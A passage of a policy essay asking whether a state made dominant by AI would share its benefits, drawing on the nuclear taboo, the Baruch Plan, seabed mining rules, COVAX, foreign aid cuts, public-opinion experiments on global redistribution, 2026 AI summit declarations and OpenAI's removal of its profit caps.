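No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, but Nina Tannenwald called it "either wrong or incomplete" in her 1999 article *The Nuclear Taboo*. The United States didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, or against Iraq in 1991, though neither could have retaliated in kind. Tannenwald argues that a taboo had developed, and that leaders came to see nuclear weapons as something a civilised country doesn't use.

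Some of the best evidence for the taboo on atomic weapons comes from people who disliked it. In March 1953, during the Korean War, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy it. They would hardly have discussed this if they had felt no pressure from the taboo.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, gives the rival explanation that leaders held back from using nuclear weapons during the Cold War because an attack would have brought nuclear retaliation, so the risks always outweighed the benefits. North Vietnam couldn't retaliate, but its Soviet and Chinese allies might have. A group of physicists who advised the Pentagon also concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would do little good in Vietnam. The United States won easily in Iraq without them.

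It is therefore hard to say how much the United States gave up by obeying the taboo. The public might not insist on it if many American lives were at stake. In an experiment that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, nearly 60 percent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians, if the alternative was an invasion in which 20,000 Americans were expected to die. The taboo has probably influenced leaders, but they have rarely had to give up a clear military advantage because of it.

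The nuclear taboo is also unusually simple, because any nuclear explosion in a war would break it and everyone would know. If a dominant state used AI to switch off another country's electricity until its government gave in, there might be few deaths and no agreement about whether the dominant state had broken any rule.

### Bombs and minerals that belonged to everyone

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every mine and factory in the world that could supply material for a bomb. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

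Under the American plan, Soviet scientists would have had to abandon their project while the Americans still had a few bombs and knew how to make more. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, but the Americans feared that if they did, the Soviet Union would build bombs in secret. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it never took effect.

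Some American supporters of the Baruch Plan sincerely wanted international control, and Stalin might have refused any plan that let inspectors into his country. Still, the United States gave up nothing. It tested two bombs in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech and kept building more. The plan shows that a leading country can make a generous offer at little risk if the other side must first give up its best chance of catching up.

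The language of shared humanity came closer to succeeding with the seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the minerals on the deep ocean floor should belong to all of humanity. Three years later the General Assembly declared them the "common heritage of mankind" by 108 votes to none, with the United States voting in favour. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned this into detailed rules. A company that wanted to mine had to survey an area big enough for two mines of equal value. An international Seabed Authority would then choose one half to reserve for developing countries, so the company couldn't keep the better half for itself.

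President Reagan refused to sign, mainly because of the mining rules. To win over the United States and other rich countries, governments rewrote those rules in 1994. They dropped the limits on production and the duty to transfer mining technology to developing countries, and they guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's council if it joined. Most rich countries then joined, but the US Senate never approved the convention.

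For decades this mattered little, because nobody could mine the deep seabed at a profit. Then governments began to worry about Chinese control of minerals for batteries and weapons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had gained its mining areas through Nauru and Tonga, applied to Washington for a permit. The Seabed Authority objected that no country alone could authorise mining in international waters.

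The United States voted for the principle when the minerals were worth almost nothing, and challenged it once they seemed valuable. States could likewise support a declaration that superintelligence belongs to humanity, then challenge it once superintelligence seemed valuable. The same could happen to rules for space, where a leader might try to make its dominance permanent. The Moon Agreement of 1979 also uses the phrase "common heritage of mankind", but none of the five countries that have landed a spacecraft on the Moon has ratified it.

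### Vaccines and foreign aid

In May 2020 Xi Jinping promised that a Chinese Covid-19 vaccine would become a "global public good", and European leaders used similar words. Rich countries helped pay for COVAX, the international vaccine scheme, but they also signed their own contracts with manufacturers. When vaccines ran short in early 2021, the European Union began requiring export licences, and Italy blocked 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

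COVAX delivered its first doses in February 2021, to Ghana. By mid-May it had delivered about 65 million, when it should have delivered at least 170 million, according to UNICEF. It reached its first billion only in January 2022. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion, its original target for 2021.

COVAX saved many lives, and many of its doses were gifts from rich countries. But those countries gave most generously after they had vaccinated most of their own people who wanted a vaccine, when a spare dose was worth little to them.

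Foreign aid has lasted longer, but rich countries have never spent much on it. In 1970 they accepted a UN target of 0.7 percent of national income, which only a few have ever met. In 2024 the United States spent a little over 0.2 percent. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and by March it had cancelled 83 percent of the programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency. Britain announced it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. In mid-2025 the OECD expected total aid from its main donors to fall by 9 to 17 percent that year.

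PEPFAR, the American programme President George W. Bush set up in 2003 to treat and prevent HIV, mostly in Africa, had better protection. Evangelical Christians were among its strongest supporters. It lost staff and clinics in the freeze, but in July 2025 Republican senators removed a $400 million cut to it from a White House bill. As with the Dissenters, it helped that politicians didn't want to offend a religious group at home, whereas the rest of the aid budget was cut despite its low cost.

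### What people give and what they support

Governments may be less generous than the people they represent. Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran an experiment with people in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. Each participant received ten tokens worth 50 cents each. They could keep a token, put it in a local account shared with three people from their own community, or put it in a world account shared by twelve people from several countries. The researchers doubled the money in the local account and tripled it in the world account, then divided each account equally among its members.

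Each token given to the world account became three. The giver got back a quarter of a token, a net loss of three-quarters, while the other eleven people gained 2.75 tokens between them. If all twelve gave everything to the world account, each ended up with 30 tokens, compared with 20 if they gave everything locally and 10 if they gave nothing.

*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011) reported that people who identified more strongly with the world as a whole gave more to the world account, even after the researchers controlled for what each person expected others to give. Related work found that people with more connections to the rest of the world gave more globally without giving less to their neighbours, so caring about humanity does not seem to require caring less about those nearby.

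But each person had only five dollars at stake. In Cognition and Culture's *The future of human cooperation*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber discussed an earlier paper on the same experiment and thought it was very slight evidence about the future of cooperation. The study also doesn't show that feeling part of humanity causes people to give, since generous people may be more likely to feel that way.

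Surveys have asked people about larger sums, but respondents don't have to pay them. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, analysed a survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries and then questioned 8,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. They described a plan to make companies buy permits for carbon emissions and divide the money equally among all the world's adults, and explained that the average person in a rich country would lose money. Even so, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans supported it.

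To check whether people claimed to support the plan only to look good, Fabre and colleagues showed some of them a list of policies that included the plan and others the same list without it. Each person said only how many policies they supported, so nobody had to reveal a view on any single one. The difference between the two averages implied that 62 percent supported the plan, close to the 65 percent who said so when asked directly. But support fell by 11 points among Americans who read a list of pros and cons, though about half still supported the plan.

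People also attached conditions to foreign aid. In the five countries, 62 percent wanted their government to give more, but only 17 percent wanted this without conditions. The other supporters most often wanted to be sure the money would reach people in need, and about half of them wanted other rich countries to give more too. Rich countries began their large cuts to aid two years later.

A later survey suggests why a government can ignore such a majority. Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, questioned 12,001 people in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Asked which group they defend when they vote, 45 percent chose all humans or all sentient beings, and 32 percent chose their fellow citizens. But when asked open questions about their concerns, they mostly wrote about the cost of living and hardly ever mentioned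 global inequality. The median respondent also underestimated support for the carbon plan in their own country by 16 points.

Suppose 70 percent of voters would like their country to share its AI with poor countries, but only 1 percent would change their vote over it. If 5 percent oppose sharing and would change their vote, a government gains votes by ignoring the majority and refusing to share. The British Dissenters succeeded because, in their case, the minority who would change their votes were the supporters. Fabre found that a programme was 4 points more popular when it included a global tax on millionaires that partly funded poor countries. That could decide a close election, but only if a party campaigned on it and wealthy opponents didn't change people's minds.

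### Declarations about AI

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments adopted a declaration that humanity should share equitably in AI's benefits. According to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 91 countries and organisations endorsed it, and its motto means "welfare for all, happiness for all". The plans it mentions for spreading computing resources, useful applications and training are all voluntary. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that some people who had hoped for a real change in how the world governs AI left with mixed feelings.

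The American position is clearest in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" and that American AI could lead a revolution "to the benefit of all mankind". Common Dreams, an American news site, expected the United States not to sign the summit's declaration, but it did. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found this noteworthy because the United States had not joined the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier. The New Delhi declaration called for no sacrifice, which probably made it easier to accept.

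Kratsios made a more specific promise about the AI infrastructure American companies would build abroad: "They build it; it's yours." He announced development loans and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help poorer countries use American systems. This could help those countries, and it would also increase American exports. Four months later, his government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, so owning an American-built data centre didn't guarantee access to the best American models.

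The United States has also opposed UN bodies that have no power to give it orders. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts can only publish assessments, but the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing them in February 2026, while 117 countries voted in favour. Kratsios complained that the Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". Independent assessments would give countries that can't test frontier AI themselves a better idea of what the leader was keeping back.

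China speaks more warmly of international cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In October, during its trade dispute with the United States, China announced rules that would have required foreign companies to get a licence to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It planned to decide case by case on licences for materials used in advanced chips. After a deal with Trump, China suspended the rules for a year, but it had shown it was willing to restrict supplies that other countries needed for AI.

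Chinese companies give away strong open-weight models, and a clinic in Kenya benefits from them whatever the motive. But free models also attract users to these companies, which trail their American competitors, and we don't know whether the Chinese companies would still give away their best models if they took the lead.

OpenAI once had a more precise commitment than either government. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it removed the caps and instead gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of its shares. Suppose the caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rule, but would now receive about $130 billion. If it paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received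 $9 trillion under the old rule, but would now receive about $2.6 trillion.

The new arrangement is therefore better for the nonprofit if OpenAI is very successful, but could be much worse if the company comes to dominate the world economy. The nonprofit will get more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years, which would make up part of the difference. OpenAI changed the rule because investors wanted ordinary shares, years before the old limits could have produced such a windfall for humanity.

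### Which conditions would survive dominance?

In these cases, whether organised groups at home accepted the cost mattered more than its size. Britain paid nearly 2 percent of its income for decades, while the United States cut an aid budget that was about a tenth of that share of its income. Dominance would at least make generosity much cheaper. Fabre calculates that 1 percent of rich countries' output is already worth about one and a half times the entire output of the world's low-income countries at market prices. A leader a hundred times richer than everyone else could end extreme poverty with a very small share of its income.

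A dominant state would find giving up power much harder than giving up money. Britain gave up profits when it banned the slave trade, but it stayed the strongest naval power and used its navy to enforce the ban. The United States kept its nuclear weapons while the taboo against using them grew. After 1945 it did accept some limits on its power through alliances, but it needed its allies. These cases give more reason to expect a dominant state to share medicine or money than to let other states stop it from doing what it wanted.

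Organised advocates could still matter if the leading state remained a democracy with close elections. Kaufmann and Pape argue that people make large sacrifices for a foreign cause mainly when they think their own society is corrupt and needs reform. So if Americans who fear AI companies' power over their own lives won rules that also limited what the companies could do abroad, they might do more for Malawi than those who appeal directly to humanity. But the British parties listened to Dissenters because they needed their votes. A small group that ruled the leading state with obedient AI wouldn't need votes, so no movement could influence it this way.

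Almost by definition, a dominant state would no longer need other countries' cooperation. That need helped to restrain Britain, which didn't want to fight France or the United States over the slave trade. Rich countries had much less to lose when they rewrote the seabed rules in 1994, because developing countries wanted them to join the treaty more than they themselves wanted to. A dominant state would have even more bargaining power and would no longer have to worry about retaliation.

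A clear rule could survive, since people can recognise a broken promise even by a powerful state. But they would need access to the facts, which the leading state might control. Clarity also wouldn't make that state obey, as COVAX's delivery targets and the rule that no country could claim the deep seabed show. A clear rule works best when people inside the strong state want to enforce it and their government still has to listen to them. Other countries would therefore do better to ask for specific commitments while the leading state still has contested elections, and to look for Americans who want the same limits for their own reasons.
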